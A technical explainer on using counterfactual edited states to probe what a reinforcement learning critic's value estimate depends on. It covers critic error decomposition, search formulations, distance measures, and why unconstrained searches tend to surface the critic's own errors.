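# Counterfactual states that flip or shift a learned value estimate

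## What a critic estimates and what an edited state can show

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many training methods also build a second neural network, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. The critic outputs a single number, and we can't tell from that number alone what the estimate depends on. A chess critic's output may be high because of an extra rook, an exposed enemy king, or some accident of its training games.

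One way to find out what a critic's value estimate depends on is to make a small change to the state and compute the estimate again. In chess, for example, we can remove a rook, leave every other piece in place, and see whether the estimate falls. Researchers call the altered state a counterfactual state. Testing an edit takes one more pass through the network. Interpreting the result is harder, because critics make mistakes and an unusual edit is likely to cause one.

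### States, rewards and the critic

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment has a state, which is a description of everything that affects what can happen next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess.

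An agent often receives only part of the state, called its observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is ahead, so an image of a door could come from many locations, each calling for a different action. Anyone who edits a state needs to know whether they are editing the state itself or only the observation. A wall added to the simulator stops the agent, but a wall painted into the image leaves the path open. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between changing the underlying state and changing only the agent's perception of it.

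Rewards that arrive later count for less. The return from time t is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, with k running from 0 upward.

The value function is the average return from a state when the agent follows its policy from there on:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, actions chosen by π].

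Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode could run forever, and it makes a goal worth more the sooner it is reached. As Murphy explains, 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so a discount of 0.9 means it lasts about ten steps on average. Discounting therefore limits what an edit can reveal. With a discount of 0.9, a goal worth 1 that lies fifty steps away adds less than 0.006 to the value, so deleting it should barely change even a perfect critic's estimate.

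(Conventions differ by one step. Murphy's worked example multiplies a reward fifteen steps away by γ¹⁵, where the formula above gives γ¹⁴. An analyst who computes returns under one convention and reads a critic trained under the other will find an error of a constant proportion that has nothing to do with the critic.)

A critic is trained by repeatedly correcting its estimates. As the agent acts, the training program records the states it visits and the rewards that follow, then computes a target for each visited state. The simplest target is the return that the agent went on to collect. A quicker one, which can be computed before the episode ends, is the next reward plus γ times the critic's current estimate for the next state. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to move the estimate towards the target. Because there are usually far more states than weights, each adjustment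 also changes the estimates for many other states, and no setting of the weights gets them all right. Training therefore aims for a low average squared error, in which each state counts according to how often it comes up. A state that never comes up doesn't count towards that average, so its estimate is only a side effect of corrections made for other states.

### Three numbers that go by the name of value

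"The value of this state" can mean three things. The value estimate, V̂(s), is the critic's output. The true value under the policy, Vπ(s), is the average discounted reward that this agent collects from s, including the effects of its mistakes. The value under best play, V*(s), is the highest average discounted reward that any policy could achieve from s.

The three values differ in how easy they are to obtain. The critic's estimate comes from a single pass through the network. The true value under the policy requires rollouts, which means starting the agent in state s many times and recording the rewards. The value under best play is usually unavailable, as Witty and colleagues point out, although in some games a stronger evaluator, such as a deep search, can substitute for it.

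The difference between the first two numbers is the critic error:

e(s) = V̂(s) − Vπ(s).

A positive error means that the critic overestimates. Witty and colleagues call this quantity value estimate error and distinguish it from V*(s) − Vπ(s), which measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible play. A critic can be accurate even when the agent plays badly. For example, if an agent reliably loses from a winning chess position, a low estimate for that position is correct.

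They also argue against relying on collected reward alone. In a state where even the best play earns nothing, an agent will collect nothing whether or not it has learned anything. The critic error is still informative there, since a good critic should output a value close to zero.

Not every value network is trained to estimate Vπ. Q-learning, a widely used method, trains a network to estimate the value of each action in each state under best play. If the agent plays worse than that, some of the gap between its estimates and its actual returns comes from its play. An analyst should find out what the network was trained to estimate before calling any gap a mistake.

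### Changing the value and changing the action

Counterfactual explanations came to reinforcement learning from the study of classifiers. A standard example is a rejected loan application that the model would have approved if the applicant's income had been higher by some amount and everything else had stayed the same. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) divide such statements into variables, which can be altered, and a score, which is the output that should change. In the reinforcement learning methods they review, the variables are features of the state and the score is the action the agent chooses. They argue for widening the score to cover whole plans and policies, but they do not propose using the value estimate.

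Most published work on counterfactual states has focused on explaining an agent's actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026; first posted in 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and finds only five that explain an agent with counterfactual states, all of which address why the agent took one action rather than another. The survey's selection stops at 2024, but the focus has not changed much since. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes the aim as generating a similar state in which the agent would act differently, and notes that applications have been confined to simplified settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, also observe that earlier counterfactual work concentrated on the policy. Their own paper is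 an exception because they change single features of the game Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and read the critic's value estimate again.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an agent is in a straight corridor, three steps from a goal worth 1, with a discount of 0.9. The reward arrives on the third step, so the value is 0.9² = 0.81. If the corridor is one step longer, the value drops to 0.729, but the agent still walks forward. Now suppose the agent is at a fork with a three-step corridor like this on each side, and happens to go left. If the left corridor is one step longer, a sensible agent goes right instead, and the value is still 0.81 even though the action has changed.

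A more important difference here is that a value estimate can be wrong, because it predicts future reward and that reward may not come. If an edit makes the agent turn right, we can observe the turn directly, whether or not it was wise. A search for value counterfactuals therefore has to deal with prediction error, while a search for action counterfactuals does not.

A change in the estimate also does not necessarily mean a change in behaviour. In actor-critic methods, including the one that Naderi and colleagues used, the policy and the critic produce separate outputs. The critic's estimates guide updates to the policy during training, but after training the policy selects actions without using them. In a Q-learning agent, the estimates determine behaviour directly, because the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimate.

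### Splitting a change in the estimate

Let s be the query state, the original from which the analysis starts, and s′ the counterfactual state. By the definition of critic error, the estimate for any state is the true value under the policy plus the error:

V̂(s) = Vπ(s) + e(s) and V̂(s′) = Vπ(s′) + e(s′).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

V̂(s′) − V̂(s) = [Vπ(s′) − Vπ(s)] + [e(s′) − e(s)].

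The change in the estimate equals the change in true value under the policy plus the change in critic error. This follows from the definition of critic error by subtraction, so it holds for any critic, policy and edit, provided the environment can run from the edited state s′. An edited image that corresponds to no state of the game has an estimate but no true value, so the decomposition is undefined. Where the agent receives only a partial observation, as in Crafter, an edited observation may fit many full states, and its true value is an average weighted by how likely each state is.

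In the corridor example, suppose the critic's estimate of 0.81 for the original state is exactly right. An edit then blocks the corridor completely, so the agent can no longer reach the goal and the true value is 0. The critic outputs 0.6. The true value has changed by −0.81, but the estimate has changed by only −0.21 because the critic now has an error of +0.6. On its own, the change of −0.21 would look like a modest, sensible response to an obstacle.

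The same reading of −0.21 could also come entirely from error. Suppose someone repaints the walls but blocks nothing. The agent walks to the goal as before, but the unfamiliar colour lowers the estimate to 0.6. The table compares these cases with two others, all starting from a correct estimate of 0.81.

| Edit to the corridor | New estimate | Change in estimate | Change in true value | Change in critic error |
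|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.6 | −0.21 | −0.81 | +0.6 |
| Walls repainted | 0.6 | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Blocked, with no response from the critic | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| One step longer | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.081 | 0 |

Reading the critic's estimate for both states fills in only the third column. The fourth requires running the agent from both states or finding other evidence about its prospects. If the estimate does not change, that shows only that the critic does not respond to the edited feature here, and the feature may still matter to the agent's actual prospects.

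Errors common to both states cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. A critic that is 0.1 too high everywhere would output 0.91 for the original corridor and 0.829 for the longer one, and the difference of −0.081 would still be exact. This helps an analyst measure the size of a change, but it is less useful for deciding whether an edit carries the estimate across a fixed line, such as from winning to losing, because a uniform error moves both estimates relative to the line.

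The critic's error also depends on which policy it is judged against. If the blocked corridor has a side passage that reaches the goal in seven steps, best play is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. But an agent that has only ever walked straight ahead may keep pushing at the wall and collect nothing, in which case the state's true value under that agent's policy remains 0. The critic's estimate of 0.6 is then close to the value of best play but 0.6 too high for the agent whose rewards it is supposed to predict. Checking the critic with a strong search and checking it with the agent's rollouts could therefore give opposite verdicts, each correct for the policy it tests.

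### Where the edited state lies

How far to trust the estimate for s′ depends partly on whether states like s′ could have come up in training. Witty and colleagues divide an environment's valid states into three classes, which they used to test an agent on the Atari game Amidar. On-policy states are those the agent encounters with more than some tiny probability when it follows its policy from the start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would encounter but this agent does not. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from the start.

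Their example is a small grid in which every move takes the agent to the right, either straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. No sequence of moves leads from the fixed start on the left to the upper left corner, but the corner is still a valid state, and an agent placed there could reach the goal. By contrast, a screen of random pixels corresponds to no configuration of the game, so it falls outside all three classes.

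Whether an edited state is on-policy, off-policy or unreachable depends on the environment as much as on the edit. In a game where gates often close across the agent's path, a blocked corridor is on-policy. If a gate closes only when someone pulls a lever that this agent never touches, the blocked corridor is off-policy. If the game has no gates, the blocked corridor is unreachable.

A state can look similar to the query state and still be unreachable from it. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a chess position that closely resembles the original but that no sequence of legal moves from the original can produce. Such a position is useless for their purpose, which is to advise a user on how to obtain a different outcome. The objection is weaker when examining a critic, because one can set up the position, run the agent from it and measure the true value as for any other state. The greater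 concern is that the critic may not have been trained on anything comparable.

The classes are only a rough guide to which states the critic saw in training. The policy changes as it learns, and most training methods add some random exploration, so a state that is off-policy for the finished agent may have come up often earlier in training. An outside evaluator cannot tell without the training records. If training kept to the same environment and its usual starting states, only the unreachable states are certain to be new to the critic.

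## Setting the target: how much the value must change and what an edit costs

Before searching for a counterfactual state, an analyst has to decide how far the value estimate must move and choose a distance, d(s, s′), that measures how much an edited state s′ differs from the query state s. The search is then an optimization problem with two common formulations, which can return different states for the same critic.

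### The constrained form and the penalty form

The constrained form looks for the cheapest edit among those that change the estimate enough:

minimize d(s, s′) subject to u·(V̂(s′) − V̂(s)) ≥ ε.

Here ε is the required size of the change and u is its direction, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. An edited state is valid if it meets the condition. With ε = 0.3 and u = −1, a drop in value from 0.5 to 0.1 gives −1 × −0.4 = 0.4, which exceeds 0.3, so the edited state is valid.

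*Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022), whose searches include raising and lowering a critic's estimate, puts u in a different place and prints a condition equivalent to V̂(s′) − V̂(s) ≥ u·ε. The two versions agree for a rise. For a fall, the printed version accepts any state whose estimate is no more than ε below the original, including the unedited query state, and rejects the drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Code for the search should therefore use the version above.

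The penalty form drops the condition and adds up two costs instead:

minimize (V̂(s′) − target)² + λ·d(s, s′).

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the search trades for one less unit of distance. This form goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their formula, λ multiplies the squared error instead of the distance, so a large λ there corresponds to a small one here. They solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the model's output is close enough to the target. In the form above, this means lowering λ.

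For example, if the query state has an estimate of 0.5, the target is 0.9 and ε is 0.3, a valid state needs an estimate of at least 0.8. Two edits are available.

| Candidate | Estimate | Distance | Valid | Total cost, λ = 0.05 | Total cost, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.5 | 0 | No | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Edit A | 0.7 | 1 | No | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Edit B | 0.88 | 2 | Yes | 0.0004 + 0.10 = 0.1004 | 0.0004 + 0.02 = 0.0204 |

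The penalty form selects A, which is invalid, at λ = 0.05 and B at λ = 0.01. The selection changes from B to A at λ = 0.0396, and above λ = 0.12 the penalty form leaves the state unchanged. The constrained form selects B and has no weight to tune.

Lowering λ until the result is valid solves this case, but it doesn't always find the smallest valid edit. Suppose three edits at distances 1, 2 and 3 reach values of 0.79, 0.81 and 0.90. The edit at distance 2 is the smallest valid one, but no λ selects it, because it beats the edit at distance 1 only if λ is below 0.004 and the edit at distance 3 only if λ is above 0.0081. As λ falls, the search jumps from the invalid edit at distance 1 straight to the edit at distance 3.

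The squared error also penalizes overshooting. When two edits at the same distance reach 0.88 and 0.99, the penalty form prefers 0.88, which is wrong if the question was how to raise the estimate by at least 0.3. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) allows a one-sided limit on the output in place of the error term. It avoids requiring the exact target because, when features are discrete, as they are in board positions, there may be no input that produces it.

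The two forms can also be combined. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) alters photographs of faces to change the age a network predicts. One of its methods minimizes a penalty of this kind but stops only when the prediction is within 0.05 of the target, with ages rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That tolerance would rule out edit A but allow edit B.

### Where to draw the line

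The analyst has to choose how much a value estimate must change for an edited state to count as a counterfactual. A classifier has a natural threshold, a change of label, but a value estimate is continuous, and almost any edit will change it slightly. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, point out that if any change in a continuous output counts, the search can return states too close to the original to be informative.

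Some value scales have a natural threshold. It is one half if the critic outputs a probability of winning, and zero if a win scores 1 and a loss −1. A flip moves the estimate across such a threshold, whereas a shift is any change of at least ε. Without draws or discounting, a win probability p corresponds to 2p − 1 on the scale from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.3 on that scale equals 15 percentage points of win probability.

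Discounting can make a win/loss threshold of one half misleading. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. A certain win on the hundredth step has a value of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would fall on the losing side. If a loss is worth −1 and the threshold is zero, a certain win stays above the threshold however far away it is. A flip can also be trivial, as when an estimate goes from 0.01 to −0.01, so it is sensible to require a minimum change as well as a crossing.

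If the value scale has no natural threshold, ε can be based on the spread of the estimates. Yeh and colleagues required the value estimate to change by two standard deviations. That is a demanding requirement, because if the estimates follow a bell curve, a state that far above the average is in the top 2.3%. *ComplAI* (2022), a general framework for assessing models, multiplies the standard deviation of the predicted quantity by a tolerance that the user picks. With either method, ε also depends on which states are sampled. In Crafter, Naderi and colleagues found that the estimate starts high and then stays near zero for most of the later part of an episode, so a sample of late states would probably give a much smaller ε than a sample from whole episodes.

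Known rewards provide a more concrete scale for ε. In Crafter, completing an achievement for the first time is worth 1 and gaining or losing a point of health is worth plus or minus 0.1, so an ε of 0.1 requires a change worth at least one health point. Naderi and colleagues took states in which the agent was about to eat a ripe plant for the first time and made the plant unripe, which changed the value estimate by an average of 0.652. A change of that size would not meet an ε of 1, the full reward, but some shortfall is reasonable because an unripe plant may ripen later.

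Their own test required only that the estimate be higher for the ripe plant, by any amount. That is adequate for checking one edit chosen in advance, but an open-ended search with the same standard would accept meaningless changes. (In a similar test with diamonds, they found that requiring a margin of 10⁻⁵ made no difference to the success rate. That margin is a ten-thousandth of the reward for one health point.)

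Any fixed threshold ε can be brittle. Spooner and colleagues show that raising it slightly may rule out a nearby state and force the search to a distant one, and there is no way to know this beforehand. They replace the threshold with a smooth score, z²·exp(−z²), where z is the change in the output divided by a chosen width. The score peaks when the change equals the width and falls on either side. This avoids a sudden cutoff, but someone still has to choose the width. A simpler precaution is to run the search at several values of ε and report the smallest edit for each.

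Some evaluations report the average distance from the target instead of setting a threshold. In *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked for an increase of 20% of the output's range. On outputs scaled from 0 to 1, the methods of Wachter and of Spooner both missed the target by about 0.1 on average, or half of the requested change. We can't work out from such an average how many edits would have passed a given threshold.

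Validity concerns only the model's output. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, searched for changes that would lower a customer's insurance premium. In one case, moving the insured contents to upper floors cut the predicted loss ratio, a measure of claim costs, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the model's 80% upper bound after the move was 0.56, higher than the original prediction. In a synthetic set of driver records, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations met the paper's reliability test, depending on the search method. A valid edit to a game state can be unreliable in the same way if most of the change in estimated value is critic error.

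### What an edit costs

"Smallest change" is ambiguous. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that alter as few features as possible from methods that keep the overall shift small, even if they alter many. The choice of measure can determine the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, squared Euclidean distance on the raw numbers led to an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. This measure counted a one-point change in either the same, even though grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores.

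They recommend adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. With this measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. In games, if a feature has the same value in more than half of the recorded states, its median absolute deviation is zero and the division fails.

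Game states often mix categories, such as the type of a tile, with numbers, such as health. Yeh and colleagues measure an edit by adding 1 for each category that changes, plus the change in each number as a fraction of its range. For images, one can add up the differences between pixels. One can also use a generator, a model trained on recorded states that produces each state from a short vector, and measure the distance between two states' vectors, called latent distance. Under all of these measures, an edit that greatly changes the agent's prospects can count as small, and one that hardly matters can count as large.

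| Distance | Large strategic change at low cost | Minor change at higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | Removing a queen: 1 | Moving three irrelevant pawns: 3 |
| Edit count plus normalized numeric change | Cutting health from 9 to 1 in Crafter: 0.89 | Turning two distant grass tiles to sand: 2 |
| Pixel distance | Erasing the ball in Pong | Brightening the whole background |
| Latent distance | Removing a small, decisive object that the generator barely represents | Changing scenery that fills the frame |

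The latent case arises because a generator trained to reproduce whole frames loses little accuracy by leaving out a tiny object. Even so, latent distance worked better for Ha and Bender. When they penalized pixel distance, neither the face nor the predicted age changed much. Penalizing latent distance allowed broader changes, and many of the altered faces gained glasses, which cover many pixels but are easy for a person to understand. When they used a separate image editor to add glasses to photographs, the predicted age rose by seven years on average. A search that kept pixel changes small could easily have missed this effect.

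Which method makes the smallest edits can also depend on how distance is measured. In the bike-sharing comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, four methods had nearly identical proximity scores, between 0.557 and 0.567, but the share of features they changed ranged from 31% to 69%. Some of those methods also count how many actions the agent would need to get from one state to the other, a measure that puts the chess positions before and after a disastrous blunder only one move apart.

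Removing a queen is a small edit that should change the value estimate a great deal, so a large change from a small edit is not evidence of a fault in the critic. The distance between the two states measures how easy they are to compare, not how much their values should differ.

### Reporting several answers, and the failures

There is usually more than one valid edit, as *ReLAX* (2021) notes for counterfactual searches in general. Several may tie for the smallest distance, especially when distance is a count of edits. Reporting just one can mislead, because it shows only one thing the estimate depends on. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the prediction depends on race, but race may still matter if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Likewise, if the smallest edit to a chess position removes a rook, the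 king's safety may still affect the critic's estimate.

Wachter and colleagues suggest finding alternatives by starting the search from different random points and keeping the distinct results. Varying the number of features that may change can also produce alternatives. Spooner and colleagues asked what would lengthen a predicted taxi trip by 20%. With one change allowed, their method added 2.16 km to the distance, and with two, it added 1.12 km and moved the trip two days later in the week. In *CounterFlowNet* (2026), reducing the weight on distance from the original produced counterfactuals that were more diverse but further from it.

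Varying the target can reveal dependencies that a single target would miss. Ha and Bender started from a face with a predicted age of 20 and set several target ages. For a target of 40, the main change was an added earring, while for 60, changes to the jaw, neck and wrinkles became more important.

Analysts should also record the queries for which they found no valid state. *FlowCF* (2026) follows a common practice of averaging distance over valid counterfactuals only and reporting the success rate separately. Without that rate, the average can favor a method that fails on harder queries. Suppose one method solves only the 10 easiest of 100 queries, at an average distance of 1, while another solves those 10 at the same distance and the remaining 90 at a distance of 3. The second method's average is 2.8, so it looks worse even though it solves 90 more queries.

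A bounded scale makes some target changes impossible. For example, an estimate of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1 can't rise by 0.3. Yeh and colleagues excluded such queries before searching, which is reasonable as long as the report gives the number excluded. Otherwise, the success rate appears to cover states that nobody tested.

Other failures are informative. When Spooner and colleagues asked for a taxi trip twice as long, the best result was an increase of 57.9%, even with every feature free to change within its permitted range. They confirmed by brute force that some of their targets were impossible. For a critic, such a confirmation would mean that no permitted edit can move the estimate far enough. An incomplete search can't establish this. They also prove that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The record should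 therefore show, for each failed query, whether the analyst tried every permitted edit or the search ran out of time.

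## Why an unconstrained search finds the critic's errors

A search for the edit that changes the estimate most also tends to find the edit with the largest error. Because the search uses only the critic's estimate, it cannot distinguish a change in true value from a change in critic error. If the analyst wants a higher estimate, an edit that adds 0.2 of critic error scores as well as one that adds 0.2 of true value.

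### The size of the selection effect

Suppose that no edit has any real effect on the agent's prospects, and that each edit changes the critic's error by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. An edit chosen in advance then shifts the estimate by zero on average, but the best of many edits shifts it, on average, in the direction the search is trying to move it.

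| Edits tried | Average largest rise | Chance that some edit rises by 0.1 | Chance that some edit rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | Over 99.9% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last two columns also matter for a search for the smallest edit that changes the value estimate by more than a threshold ε. Such a search doesn't maximize the change, but with enough candidates, some edit will pass the threshold through the critic's error alone. A threshold that is strict for one planned edit can therefore be lax for a search. A chess position with 20 pieces has 880 candidate edits that move one piece to an empty square and more than 350,000 that move two, ignoring the rules on where pieces may stand.

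When edits also change the true value, error accounts for only part of the apparent change. If the true changes are also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent of the errors, whose standard deviation is 0.05, then error makes up a fifth of any apparent change on average: 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.2. The largest apparent rise among 10,000 edits averages about 0.43, of which about 0.09 is error. If the errors vary as much as the true changes do, error makes up half of the apparent change on average.

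These figures assume that the critic is equally reliable for every edit, which is optimistic. Suppose again that no edit has a real effect, but 100 of the 10,000 edits produce strange states, where the change in the critic's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest rise among those 100 averages 0.50, compared with 0.19 among the other 9,900, so the search will almost certainly return one of the strange states.

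### When edits share an error

The critic's errors are rarely independent, because the same weights produce every estimate and similar states tend to get similar errors. If every pair of error changes has a correlation of ρ, the average largest rise is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, an average of 0.13 falls to 0.09 and an average of 0.19 falls to 0.14.

Some correlation between the error changes of different edits is unavoidable, because each change e(s′) − e(s) includes the error on the same query state s. If the critic underestimates the query state by 0.05, that error adds 0.05 to the estimated rise from every edit. An analyst who picks a query state because its estimate looks oddly low is more likely to have picked an underestimate, and then almost any edit will seem to raise the value.

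Errors can also be more convincing when they are correlated across states. Suppose a critic overestimates every state with a diamond next to the agent, whether or not the agent can mine it. The ten highest-scoring edits may then all add a diamond, and this single error can be mistaken for ten independent pieces of evidence. Rerunning the critic won't reveal the error, since a fixed network normally returns the same estimate for the same state.

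### Errors on familiar states

This matters more when critic errors are large, and they can be large even on states from the agent's own play. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested critics from two popular training methods, PPO and TRPO, on a simulated two-legged walker. On data held out from training, the critics closely matched their training targets but differed from the true value under the policy by about 50%.

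A critic can match its targets and still be wrong because the targets are partly estimates. In these methods, each target is the previous network's estimate plus a correction based on recent rewards. The inaccurate critics were still useful in training, where a critic is used to reduce noise in the policy's updates. Agents trained without a critic earned just over a tenth as much reward as those trained with one. Good play is therefore weak evidence that an agent's critic is accurate.

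Later work suggests that the problem persisted. Marchesini and Amato (2023) report in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that value networks get stuck in poor solutions and have difficulty fitting actual returns. They searched among slightly altered copies of the network for a better fit, and the resulting policies achieved higher returns.

Both papers used continuous control tasks, so the 50% figure may not carry over to a chess critic. An average error also doesn't determine how much of a given change is wrong. A critic that always output half the true value would have a 50% error everywhere, but every change in its output would have the right direction and half the right size.

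### Why errors grow on unfamiliar states

Ordinary training often corrects the critic's overestimates. The agent heads for an overrated state and collects less reward than the critic predicted, so the training program lowers the estimate. States the agent never reaches don't get this correction.

The clearest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded experience and cannot try anything new. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained pairs of agents to control a simulated one-legged robot. Both agents in a pair used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one acted in the environment to collect it. The agent that did not collect data did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable. When they trained an agent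 on a million steps recorded from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because its critic overrated them.

Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. It arises when the records contain little or nothing similar to what the critic has to evaluate. Even where similar data exists, training gives it little weight if it is rare.

Bootstrapping, the use of the critic's own estimates as training targets, then spreads the error to other states. With a discount of 0.99, an overestimate of 0.5 in one state can raise the estimate for a state ten steps earlier by 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45. Small errors can also build up. If every step adds 0.01, the total error approaches 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) points out that offline training collects no new experience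 that could stop this accumulation.

Taking the maximum of noisy value estimates biases the result upward. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5 and the critic's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.58. Q-learning uses that estimate in its target, so the overestimate of about 0.08 passes to earlier states. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) describes a similar effect in actor-critic methods that reuse old experience, where each policy update selectively exploits small errors in the critic.

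Critics trained by PPO avoid the bias that comes from maximizing over actions, because their targets are based on the actions the agent actually took. An edit search reintroduces the maximization, but over states. It runs after training has ended, so nothing corrects the estimates it exploits.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

Most offline reinforcement learning research concerns unfamiliar actions in recorded states, whereas edits can create unfamiliar states. A recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. To compute a target, the training program takes the recorded next state and uses the critic to estimate the value of the action the current policy would choose there, which may not be in the records. If an edit produces a new state, every action in that state is new as well.

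The standard remedies reflect this focus. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), uses a generator to propose actions like those recorded in similar states, and lets the agent choose only among small variations on them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), as Zhang and colleagues summarize it, lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions and raises those for recorded ones. Neither method gives the critic any data on a chess position with a rook deleted, and BCQ's generator would also be extrapolating there.

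BCQ does include one measure aimed at states. It trains two critics and relies mainly on the lower estimate, which penalizes next states where the two estimates differ. But those next states still come from the records, so training that is conservative about actions doesn't ensure conservative estimates for edited states.

*Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) treats the recorded actions as lying near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible actions. In its analysis, the critic's error grows slowly for small steps along the surface and faster for steps away from it. If states behave the same way, an edit that turns one common position into another is safer than an equally large edit that produces something unlike any recorded position. However, the paper's analysis and experiments cover only actions.

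### What normalization layers do

A network's design affects how extreme its estimates become on unfamiliar input. Layer normalization, a common component, rescales a layer's activations to the same mean and spread for every input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small networks on simple curves and tested them far outside the training range. Networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, so their outputs grew without limit. With a single normalization layer anywhere in the network, the outputs soon levelled off.

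They also prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. With a normalization layer, the expected output has a finite bound for any training data and any input. Without the layer, some training sets lead to an unbounded expected output. The guarantee depends on the training process. They show that a normalized network can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

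The same idea applies to critics. *WOMBET* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses layer normalization in a robot-learning system and notes that it limits the size of an estimate to the length of the final layer's weight vector times the length of the activation vector. This limit can be loose. With 256 normalized activations, the activation vector has a length of about 16 (before any learned rescaling), so a weight vector of length 0.5 allows estimates from −8 to 8. The limit therefore doesn't exclude any estimate on a value scale from −1 to 1.

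Normalization therefore prevents absurdly large estimates, but it does not make moderate ones correct. It can even make errors harder to notice, because an estimate of 40 on a scale that ends at 1 is obviously wrong, while an estimate of 0.9 could be right. Normalization probably helps least in board games, where an edited position uses the same zeros and ones as any other. The combination of pieces may be unfamiliar even though no input is unusually large.

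### Are counterfactuals just adversarial examples?

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers usually find one by searching for the smallest change that alters the model's output, which is also how Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but argued that adversarial methods use unsuitable distance measures and produce inputs that do not represent possible worlds.

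Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. A distance measure that favours changes to few features doesn't separate them, because attackers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Requiring that the input could exist in the real world doesn't either, because some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift conclude that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. "Your income was too low" explains a decision because income is a meaningful quantity, unlike the brightness of one pixel.

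A mathematical comparison supports the claim that the methods coincide. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, analysed models that are approximately linear near the original input. With suitable settings, Wachter's method and two well-known attacks all make the same change:

δ = (target − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original input and w is its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each feature. For example, if a critic's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the analyst wants a rise of 0.1, the change to the state is (0.12, 0.16). The formula uses the critic's output and gradient but not the true value, so the result is the same whether the critic is right or wrong about the edited state.

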